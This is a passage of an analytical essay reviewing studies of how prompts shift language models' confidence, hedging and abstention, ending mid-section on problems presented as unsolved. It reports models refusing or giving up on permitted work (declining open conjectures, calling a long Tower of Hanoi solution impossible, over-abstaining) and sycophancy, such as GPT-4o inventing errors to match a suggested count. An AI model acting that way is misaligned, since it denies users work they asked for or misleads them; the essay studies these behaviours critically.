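The reminder in the prompt was "Please think quickly if you find it easy", which leaves the model to judge the difficulty. Across three model sizes and five benchmarks, the change in average length ranged from −14% to +5%. Accuracy fell in nine of the 15 comparisons, but never by more than five percentage points. The models may have been unable to apply the condition. When Liu and colleagues asked the smallest of the three to classify problems by difficulty, it correctly called only 15% of the grade-school problems easy, and it tended to choose "medium" when that was an option.

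Training can make the length of a model's solutions depend on such a label. Liu and colleagues trained the models on short solutions to easy problems and long solutions to hard ones, each with the matching difficulty sentence at the start, and also trained them to cut redundant steps. The largest model's average solution to a grade-school problem shrank from 717 tokens to 263, while its accuracy rose from 95.6% to 97.0%. Without the difficulty sentences in the training data, the average was 361 tokens, so most of the reduction didn't depend on the label.

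Even without a direct test, the odds standard suggests roughly how much a label should matter. Models already register how hard competition problems are for people, so calling one "PhD-level" should barely change their confidence. The label should matter more when the difficulty isn't apparent, as with the irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's economics exam.

A stated pass rate is more informative if it describes the model itself. Suppose a model usually solves 60% of the questions in some field, and a user truthfully adds that it solves only 20% of the questions in this set. If the questions it solves look the same in both sets, and the questions it fails do too, its odds of success should fall to a sixth, so confidence of 0.8 should become 0.4. "Only 20% of students solve this" justifies a smaller change, or none. Nobody seems to have run this experiment either, though Laubrock's work on stated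 frequencies suggests that models would adjust their confidence by the wrong amount.

Such an experiment would also need a neutral control sentence, since *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding context unrelated to difficulty shortened models' reasoning and made them give the maximum confidence score more often. The effect on confidence was statistically clear but tiny, because the model nearly always chose 98 or 99 on the numerical scale.

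### Suggested numbers

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested what happens when a prompt states a number that the model is supposed to work out. Six models looked for language errors in 123 four-sentence passages, in each of which a human annotator had found three to seven errors. The prompt either gave no number or said that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer. The table shows how far, on average, the models' reported totals were from the annotator's count.

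| | No number | True count | Two too many | Two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | +0.03 | +2.00 | −1.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | +0.15 | +2.00 | −1.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | −0.02 | +1.98 | −1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | −0.02 | +1.85 | −1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.37 | −2.40 | −2.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.75 | −2.83 | −2.89 | −3.03 |

The high and low numbers in the prompts always differed by four. Switching between them changed the totals from the GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82–94% of that gap, and those from the two Gemini models by about 0.2 and 0.1. The Gemini models weren't necessarily more careful, since they missed errors under every prompt. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported seven errors too many, so even an inflated number brought its total closer to the truth.

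In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one error when it was given no number, and its correction was valid. When told to expect six errors, it reported exactly six, repeating the valid correction and adding five false ones, including four about spaces that weren't there. In another passage with four errors, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to expect a low number reduced the errors it reported from 11 to two.

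The totals changed much more than the models' ability to find errors. On 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for corrected text and compared the edits with those of two annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving the models the true count raised a score based only on totals by 0.22 on average, but raised a score based on the edits by 0.04.

The suggested numbers were deliberately wrong, but the models had no way to know that. They could reasonably treat a suggested number as evidence and look again, as a proofreader might after finding one error on a page that a client insists has six. Only the invented errors were clearly a mistake. Yang notes that the design can't distinguish *anchoring*, the human tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, from imitation or obedience to the instruction. The results also don't show that telling a model "you are probably about 60% sure" would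 move its stated confidence by the same proportion, because an error count is not a confidence score.

Researchers often show a model a few solved examples, each with a confidence score, to teach it the reply format. Those scores are about other questions, so they are no evidence about the next one. Yet *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that very high example scores pushed the models' own scores up. When the example scores were identical, the models tended to give nearly the same score every time, which made their scores useless for ranking answers. Example scores that were close but not identical worked better. The choice of examples also affected accuracy, so the examples changed more than how the models expressed themselves.

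### Demands and certainty phrases

Unlike a number, a demanding tone doesn't suggest a particular answer. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, tested how such a tone affects hedging. Three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each answered 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions in three versions, giving 900 responses. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one ended with "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then rated the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

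| Added text | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to add caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| None | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The main result is that the hedging score on opinion questions fell from 2.38 to 0.43. About two-fifths of that drop occurred because the invitation had raised hedging above its ordinary level; the demand alone lowered the score by 1.16 points. On factual questions, the demand had almost no hedging to remove, because questions such as who wrote *Hamlet* leave little room for doubt. The experiment therefore can't show whether a demand removes hedges that a user needs. Testing that would require factual questions that the models often get wrong.

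The results are also limited because each model answered each version only once, and because GPT-4o-mini's scores matched a human rater's in 67% of the 100 responses checked, though they were within one point in 92%. More importantly, the experiment measured neither stated confidence nor accuracy. "No qualifiers" is an instruction about style, and a model that obeys it may be just as unsure as before. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had left out the qualifiers only because the user had asked for none, and that this was misleading.

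By the odds standard, a demand gives no reason to change confidence, because people demand straight answers to easy and hard questions alike. A user's certainty about a particular answer does give a reason, because confident speakers are more often right. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put a right or wrong answer from the user into 42,000 factual questions and varied the wording around it. The user's stated certainty had a comparatively large effect on the accuracy of the 14 models. Pressure such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" changed accuracy by at most two points compared with the relaxed version, and the stakes changed it by at most four. This is broadly how a sensible listener would respond.

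The models' responses weren't always sensible. When the user wrote "we think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, a wrong X lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%, although the pronoun is hardly evidence that X is right. Seo and colleagues also found that users' opinions raised the models' confidence on difficult questions. All of these prompts except the plain questions contained a possible answer, so the results show how tone changes the influence of a suggested answer, but not what tone does when the user suggests nothing.

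Persuasion after the first answer can be worse for calibration. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), models answered a question and then received a randomly chosen persuasive message. They became more overconfident on the second turn, and their confidence and correctness sometimes moved in opposite directions.

Researchers have also put single certainty phrases into prompts since at least 2023, with mixed results. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that adding "possibly" to factual statements improved calibration more consistently than adding numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident". One suggested explanation is that models have seen fewer numerical phrases in training. More surprisingly, in some instruction-tuned models, answers at a given level of confidence were right more often with "certainly" than without it. A phrase can thus improve a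 calibration score by lowering confidence in all statements, even when it carries no information about which ones are true.

### A record of successes and failures

A record of the model's own past results should change its confidence more than any other cue. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether it does. They first measured how well models predict their own success without a record. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the chance of solving each one in a single attempt, with a warning that failure would be very costly. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the task before predicting whether it can.

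Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart, though in the Claude family overconfidence fell steadily with capability.

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor. It received nine programming tasks in sequence and, for each one, stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Earlier tasks stayed in the conversation, along with the model's code and the outcomes. If the model declined a task, it received no feedback on whether it would have succeeded.

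Barkan and colleagues took the tasks from two pools: 271 that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They built all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine places, so the chance of success was exactly 50% at every step, whatever had come before. (For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit.) This makes the results easy to interpret. If H is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and F the share of unsolvable ones, then

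acceptance rate = ½ (H + F)  and  expected profit per task = ½ (H − F)

A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average. One that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per task, and one that accepts all the solvable tasks and none of the unsolvable ones earns 50 cents.

The models differed widely in how they used the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions somewhat and cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth task, so its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth task than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so general capability doesn't explain the pattern.

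AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several small ones. The successful models had mostly become more selective, with little improvement in telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. This makes sense, because a simple running record mainly shows a model that it fails more often than it predicted. To learn *which* tasks it fails, a model would have to find what the failures have in common, which is hard with only eight outcomes. Larger histories can help. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that past answers with their results improved predictions of whether new answers were right, even when the researchers only put the history in the prompt and did no further training.

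All the models still predicted success rates above 50% at the ninth task, which Barkan and colleagues count as overconfidence. The predictions were too high compared with the true rate, but a model could make such a prediction and still have learned enough from the record. Suppose a model starts out expecting to solve 80% of tasks, and gives that expectation the same weight as a record of eight successes in ten tasks. After four more successes and four failures, it should expect to solve (8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%. A fall from 80% to only 78% would make sense only if the original expectation had the weight of more than 100 tasks. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's modest reduction may be defensible, but GPT-4.1 barely lowered its prediction, which is hard to defend.

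Besides its record, the model was given instructions that described some contracts as "*very* challenging" and called accepting a task and then failing it a sign of overconfidence. After every task, a message also reminded it to reflect on past results. The opening instructions didn't change, so they can't by themselves explain a change between the first task and the ninth, but the reminders accumulated along with the outcomes. Running the experiment with the reminders and either no outcomes or false ones would separate the two effects. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model solved or every model failed. General difficulty therefore predicted success perfectly, and the experiment didn't test whether a model can identify its own particular weaknesses.

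A third experiment removed the verdicts. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. A model's own work in progress seems to be a less useful record than a list of graded outcomes, at least for these models from 2024 and 2025.

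### Whether decisions follow the estimates

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the contractors' decisions made sense given their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted tasks from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how each model must value money if its threshold is the point of indifference between accepting and declining:

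p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, u(w) is how much the model values it, and p is the threshold. If u(0) is 0, u(1) is 1 and the threshold at zero profit is 0.8, then u(−1) must be −4, so losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. A small drop in confidence could therefore make them decline many more tasks.

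Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, and that the poor results came from estimates that were too high. The agreement with a threshold supports this, but the second step adds little because it can't fail. The equation yields values that rise with profit for any thresholds between 0 and 1. The first step is also easier to pass than it looks. A model that accepts every task agrees perfectly with a threshold of zero, and each model wrote its decision immediately after its estimate, which encourages it to make the two match. The apparent aversion to risk may partly result from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

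The conclusion may be compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that models barely adjust their abstention to the penalty for a wrong answer, because Barkan and colleagues never varied the penalty. A model can apply a threshold consistently without moving it when the penalty changes. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Decisions largely agreed with stated confidence at penalties up to 5, but this agreement broke down on hard questions at penalties of 10 or more. Instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

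## Abstention options and instructions

How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the option is presented in the prompt. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined a question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. But GPT-4o declined 57% of the factual questions in the four-option test described earlier, after a short warning that did not specify a penalty for errors.

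### Confidence and a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues explain abstention in two stages. The model forms some internal confidence in its answer, then compares it with a threshold and tends to decline if the confidence falls short. If C is the confidence and T the threshold, then

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ))

The model abstains half the time when C equals the threshold T. The switch from abstaining to answering is abrupt when τ is small and becomes more gradual as τ grows. With a large τ, the model answers some questions where C is below T and declines some where C is above it.

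Testing this requires a measure of confidence that isn't influenced by the option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in a first phase, when it had to answer each of 1,000 questions from the SimpleQA dataset. They took the token probability of each answer option it chose and used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match its accuracy. In the second phase, GPT-4o could also decline to answer.

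The best-fitting threshold was 77%, with a τ of 20 percentage points. On this curve, GPT-4o declines 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%, and 27% of the time when it is 97%. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's topic and wording, its general difficulty or the availability of relevant text, but the fit was loose, at 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

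Under the formula λ / (1 + λ), a threshold of 77% corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 for a wrong answer. But the warning in the prompt covered the consequences of errors and also included the false statement that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. A model that believed this of one question in five should multiply its confidence in any option by 0.8, which would lower 77% to 62%. The fitted threshold therefore reflects both real caution and a sensible response to misleading information.

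GPT-4o's abstentions also removed more right answers (337) than wrong ones (229). Abstaining this way is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

### Intervening on each stage

In the third phase, steering Gemma 3 27B moved its abstention rate from 28.2% to as high as 66.5% and as low as 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was only 5.5 points higher at the highest abstention rate (59.2%) than at the lowest (53.7%).

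Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the steering effect to changed confidence, but the way they built the steering direction weakens that estimate. They contrasted 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to the abstention option with 25 on which the preference was weak. The direction captured the model's preference for answering over abstaining as well as its confidence that the answer was right.

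The measure of "changed confidence" has the same problem. It is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than the best answer. A strong link between changed confidence and abstention is therefore nearly guaranteed. The experiment shows that a direction in the activations controls abstention, but not that it does so by changing the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

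A follow-up by Kumaran avoids part of this problem. It derived a direction for stated confidence from Gemma 4's activations before the prompt mentioned abstention, then removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing activations along this direction towards low confidence still raised abstention, while pushing them towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained.

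The fourth phase targeted the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose an answer, silently rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated number. Otherwise it was to ask an all-knowing model for help. They varied the number from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Higher numbers produced more abstention, and GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the instruction. The fitted point at which it abstained half the time was

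T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have T equal to C. At 80% confidence, however, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the instructed threshold was 46%, and even at 100% confidence it did so at a threshold of 82%. It was more reluctant to answer than the instruction required at every level of confidence, though its silent ratings may have been lower than the rescaled token probabilities that stand in for them here.

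The other models weighed confidence against the threshold differently. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen 80B, 1.05 in DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and 0.66 in Gemma 3 27B. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically clear effect. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the instruction, so whether Gemma appeared to follow the threshold depended on the phrasing.

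### Cautionary and neutral wording

The follow-up also shows how much a warning contributes. Kumaran asked the models to keep or withdraw answers they had already given, so the wording of the second prompt couldn't affect accuracy.

The standard prompt told the model to be very careful, stated that some questions had no correct option, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." The neutral prompt left all of this out. On SimpleQA, the warning roughly doubled GPT-4o's abstention rate, from 34.6% with the neutral prompt to 72.2% with the standard one.

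The models also responded very differently to the same warning. The table shows how often four of them abstained on SimpleQA with the standard prompt. The last two columns give d′ (discrimination) and c (reluctance to answer), calculated with the earlier signal detection formulas.

| | Abstained after a right answer | Abstained after a wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 84.6% | 0.63 | +0.70 |
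| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 75.1% | 0.37 | +0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% | 16.9% | 0.12 | −1.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% | 13.1% | 0.37 | −1.31 |

Gemma 3 abstained on 68% of all questions and Qwen 3 on 9%, but the two models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones equally well, so Gemma's more frequent abstention is not a sign of better self-knowledge.

The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's drop in abstention from 72.2% to 34.6% is that its threshold (c) moved while its discrimination (d′) stayed the same. In that case, d′ would remain 0.63, c would fall from +0.70 to about −0.33, and GPT-4o would abstain after 26% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Kumaran reports that abstention stayed more common after wrong answers than after right ones in all eight combinations of model and question set, under both prompts. This is consistent with a threshold shift, but also with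 a moderate change in d′.

Lower confidence could also produce this pattern, as it could with any change in c. Saying that some questions have no correct option gives the model a reason to doubt every answer, while "better to be safe than sorry" concerns only how bad a wrong answer would be. Removing each sentence on its own would show how much it contributes.

An older study provides enough detail to check whether discrimination changes. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with an option labelled "I Don't Know/None of the above". They removed the correct answer from half of the questions, which made that option the right choice for those questions. They compared three prompts: one that only listed the option, one that warned of the consequences of a wrong answer, and a harsher one meant to apply emotional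 pressure.

The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo on 900 questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. The second row and d′ are calculated from the published rates. d′ measures how well the model distinguished questions that had a correct answer from those that didn't.

| | Option only | Warning | Harsher warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, when one was available | 48.0% | 42.6% | 38.4% |
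| Abstained, when a right answer was available | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| Abstained, when none was available | 33% | 51% | 62% |
| d′ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The ordinary warning made GPT-4 Turbo abstain more on both kinds of question without changing its ability to tell them apart. The harsher warning increased abstention further and may have slightly reduced that ability, although a difference of this size could be chance. The harsher warning didn't increase abstention further in every model. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, abstained on 20% of the questions without a warning, 53% with the ordinary warning and about 44% with the harsher one.

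### Abstention inflation

A prompt can increase abstention even if it contains no warning. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third choice. They call the resulting rise in abstention on questions with a definite answer *abstention inflation*.

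The study used 500 problems from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic problems that take up to 20 steps, and 500 from FOLIO, a set that people wrote in ordinary language. Half the conclusions in each sample were true and half were false, so the answer "Unknown" was never correct.

| | FLD accuracy, without → with option | FLD abstention | FOLIO accuracy, without → with option | FOLIO abstention |
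|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, counting every abstention as a failure. The share of wrong true-or-false answers also fell, from about 21% to 6%, so the option was worth having if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.3 times the reward for a right one.

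The name of the abstention option had little effect. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to another position, or labelling the choices A, B and C, also made little difference.

The same addition had almost no effect on four-option questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning, lowering accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on just 5.6% of one four-option reasoning set, even though it got only 50.6% right without the option, so high ability doesn't explain the small effect. The four-option format doesn't prevent abstention either, since GPT-4o declined more than half of its SimpleQA questions after a warning. The effect seems to depend on the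 kind of task as well as the prompt.

### Did the models know the answers?

To find out whether the models had abstained on problems they could solve, Ling and colleagues removed the option and asked those problems again. The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% they would expect from guessing. If they knew a share *a* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

0.661 = a + ½ × (1 − a)

which gives a = 0.32. Ling and colleagues conclude that at least 32% of the abstentions concealed an answer the model knew.

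The calculation assumes that the models either knew the answer to a problem or flipped a coin. If they instead had some evidence about every problem and a 66% chance of getting each one right, they would score the same 66.1% without being sure of any answer. Abstaining would then be correct whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about twice the reward for a right one. The result shows that the models often had useful information about the problems they declined, but not how many of the answers they knew.

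The models also abstained more often on problems they would have got wrong. Combining the retest with the overall accuracy suggests that they abstained on about 57% of these problems and 29% of those they would have solved. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.7, similar to GPT-4o's on SimpleQA. Models trying to express uncertainty could produce the same pattern if their confidence threshold for answering was too high for the task.

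GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD look like one of the best cases for genuine uncertainty, though Ling and colleagues call them the clearest single case against it. Their reason is that the model abstained on more problems (69.4%) than it had solved without the option to abstain (61.9%). But many of those solutions must have been lucky guesses. On Ling and colleagues' own assumption, an accuracy of 61.9% means that the model knew 24% of the answers and guessed the other 76%. When forced to answer the problems on which it had abstained, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

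Two other results are stronger evidence of unnecessary abstention. In one of the six combinations of model and problem set, accuracy on the declined problems reached 83.4% when the model was forced to answer. Abstention also exceeded 20% on some FLD problems that needed only one to three steps. It rose with the number of steps, but the rank correlation was modest (0.32).

### When "Unknown" is a real answer

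In these tasks, "Unknown" also means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and both FLD and FOLIO contain problems for which it is the correct label. Adding the option therefore changes the question. A model choosing only between true and false can assume that one of them is correct, but when "Unknown" is also an option, failing to find a proof either way is evidence for it.

Ling and colleagues tested 300 problems of this kind from each set, and the models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of them. If true, false and unknown conclusions were equally common, and the models behaved as they did in the experiments, they would choose "Unknown" correctly on about 85 of every 300 problems and incorrectly on 69. "Unknown" would therefore be right 55% of the time they chose it. If they had to choose true or false on the problems where they chose "Unknown", they would be right only about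 30% of the time, because most of those problems would have no correct true-or-false answer.

The models' behaviour would therefore be sensible on the full mix of problems. It looks bad in the main experiment because Ling and colleagues left out every problem for which "Unknown" was correct, and nothing in the prompt revealed this. The success of "Triangular" doesn't refute this explanation, because in a logic task that offers "True", "False" and an irrelevant word, the most natural use for the third choice is to mean "neither".

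When Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because nobody could answer the problem, the models gave the second reason 94.6–100% of the time. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, but a model that had mistakenly judged the facts to be insufficient would give the same reason. Its explanation would follow from its error about the logic.

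A better test would use true-or-false questions for which "neither" isn't a natural possibility, such as whether one city has more residents than another. If offering "Unknown" still caused widespread abstention on facts the models knew, the option's logical meaning couldn't explain the abstention.

### Reasoning traces and layers

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the right answer internally and then override it. To support this, they used a separate language classifier to label each model's written reasoning as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or leaving it open. The classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. This 2.6-point increase is much smaller than the 19.8-point loss of accuracy.

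However, the classifier was imprecise. It found the correct answer in only about 66% of the reasoning from the original condition, although the models were right 79% of the time. On the problems where the models abstained, 40.6% of the reasoning pointed to the correct answer, 37.4% to the opposite one and 22.1% to neither. Guessing would produce a similar near-even split between correct and opposite answers. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and rely on the forced retest instead.

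The layer-by-layer test used versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which roughly shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Adding the "Unknown" option sharply raised the probability of "Unknown" only in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, the log-probability of "Unknown" rose by 11.7 in the version trained on example instructions and answers, 5.4 in the original model and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

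The test tracked only the word "Unknown" and didn't check whether the middle layers contained the correct choice between true and false, so it can't show that later layers overrode a correct choice. A model also settles on its next word in the late layers, and listing a word in the prompt as a possible reply should make that word more likely there.

The differences between the versions are more informative, because they suggest that training on example answers made models respond more strongly to an extra option. Results from Google's Gemma 4 family partly support this. The instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest models abstained more than the original versions, but this difference nearly disappeared in the two largest. Training on examples of refusal could teach a model to use such an option too readily, though these comparisons don't show which examples were responsible.

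### The dispute over acting on stated confidence

If abstention comes from comparing confidence with a threshold, a model's stated confidence should predict which questions it declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that it did in all four models they analysed, even after accounting for token probability. In their programming-contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions largely matched their estimates. Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the models they tested kept answering when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain.

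The clearest example is GPT-5-nano on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, but its decisions followed this rule only 19% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain this, since Wang and colleagues judged each decision by the confidence the model itself stated.

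Overconfidence partly explains other models' poor decisions. Qwen3-Next-Think stated an average confidence of 94%, which would justify answering at penalties up to about 14. Its decisions agreed with the rule 49% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. A model that declines every question also scores zero, so the improvement shows that GPT-5-nano should have abstained far more, but not that its stated confidence was a good guide to which questions it could answer.

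Part of the dispute comes from differences in what the studies tested. Kumaran and colleagues' second phase tested only whether models apply a threshold consistently, while Wang and colleagues tested whether models move it when the stakes change.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did respond when Kumaran and colleagues changed the threshold in their fourth phase. The two prompts differed in several ways:

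| | Kumaran and colleagues, fourth phase | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt specified | The confidence threshold | The penalty for a wrong answer |
| Instruction about answering | Answer only above the threshold | Provide your best answer |
| Result of declining | Help from an all-knowing model | A score of zero |
| Confidence rating | Silent, before the decision | Written in the same reply as the answer |

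The most likely cause is that GPT-4o was given the threshold directly, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. Wang and colleagues' request for a "best answer" may also have discouraged abstention. They tried adding an instruction to abstain when "not confident enough", with almost no effect, but they still requested a best answer and didn't say how much confidence was enough.

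Hard questions are a less likely explanation. Kumaran tested four reasoning models on four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. Each model saw its earlier answer and reasoning and had only to keep or withdraw the answer, rather than decide whether to abstain while also solving the problem.

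The choice of models and prompts also exaggerated the difference between the two sets of results. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, even with the cautionary prompt. Gemma did not follow the instructed threshold until the researchers found a paraphrase that worked. Both cases resemble what Wang and colleagues found, so the positive results show what some models can do with a suitable prompt, not how models usually behave.

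Even when a model's stated confidence matches its decisions, the model may not be using the number it reported. Kumaran asked for confidence in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its rating when it decided whether to abstain. Something else must have influenced both replies, such as the model's internal readiness to stand by its answer. Wang and colleagues' models gave their confidence and their answer in one reply, so they could have used the number, but mostly didn't.

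A direct test would give the same models the same questions in prompts that differ only in whether they state a penalty of 9 or the equivalent threshold of 90%. If only the stated threshold increased abstention, the models would be having trouble converting a penalty into a threshold. If neither did, they would be failing to apply a threshold even when given one.

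## Problems presented as unsolved or impossible

A model may decline a problem known to be unsolved before trying it, whereas models in the abstention experiments could try a question first. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) reports that when researchers supplied a paper for context, Google's Gemini models occasionally recognized the statement they were asked to prove as one of the paper's conjectures and refused to attempt it because it was an open problem. When the researchers removed the paper and gave only the statement and its definitions, the models typically attempted the proof.

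This resembles a paired test of the "open" cue because the statement stayed the same. But removing the paper removes the related results and earlier attempts it contains as well as the cue, and Woodruff and colleagues found that relevant papers generally helped the model construct correct proofs.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) addresses a machine-learning question that had been open for over a decade. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 often declined to work on the question after identifying it as unsolved, and that the researchers had the same difficulty with every model they used. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a problem by pointing to humans' failed attempts.

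Still, models don't always refuse. In another of the Google cases, a researcher asked Gemini to find an open question in a paper and solve it. Gemini chose a 2015 conjecture about assigning items that arrive one at a time, and disproved it with a counterexample with three items and two recipients. Here the request made clear that the researcher wanted an open problem.

### Tasks that look too long

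Models have also given up on problems with well-known solutions because the answer looked too long to write out. The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, quotes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, which worked out this number and then called it "impossible" to generate all the moves manually. Goedecke argues that much of the collapse on hard puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* happened because the models would not write out the solution, rather than because they could not find it.

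At ten tokens a move, the full list would take about 10,000 tokens, which is long but possible. However, a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 without an error only 36% of the time (0.999^1023). Goedecke also tried a small Qwen model after removing its tendency to refuse. It attempted the eight-disk puzzle and failed about halfway through. A model that wrongly calls a task impossible can therefore still be right that it would probably fail. Goedecke adds that it is hard to tell whether a model mistakenly believes the task is impossible or has some awareness of the limit on its output length.

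Older models asked to count from zero to 100 might write the numbers up to ten, then dots, then "99, 100". Current models usually do such tasks in full or write a program to do them.

### How much weight "open" deserves

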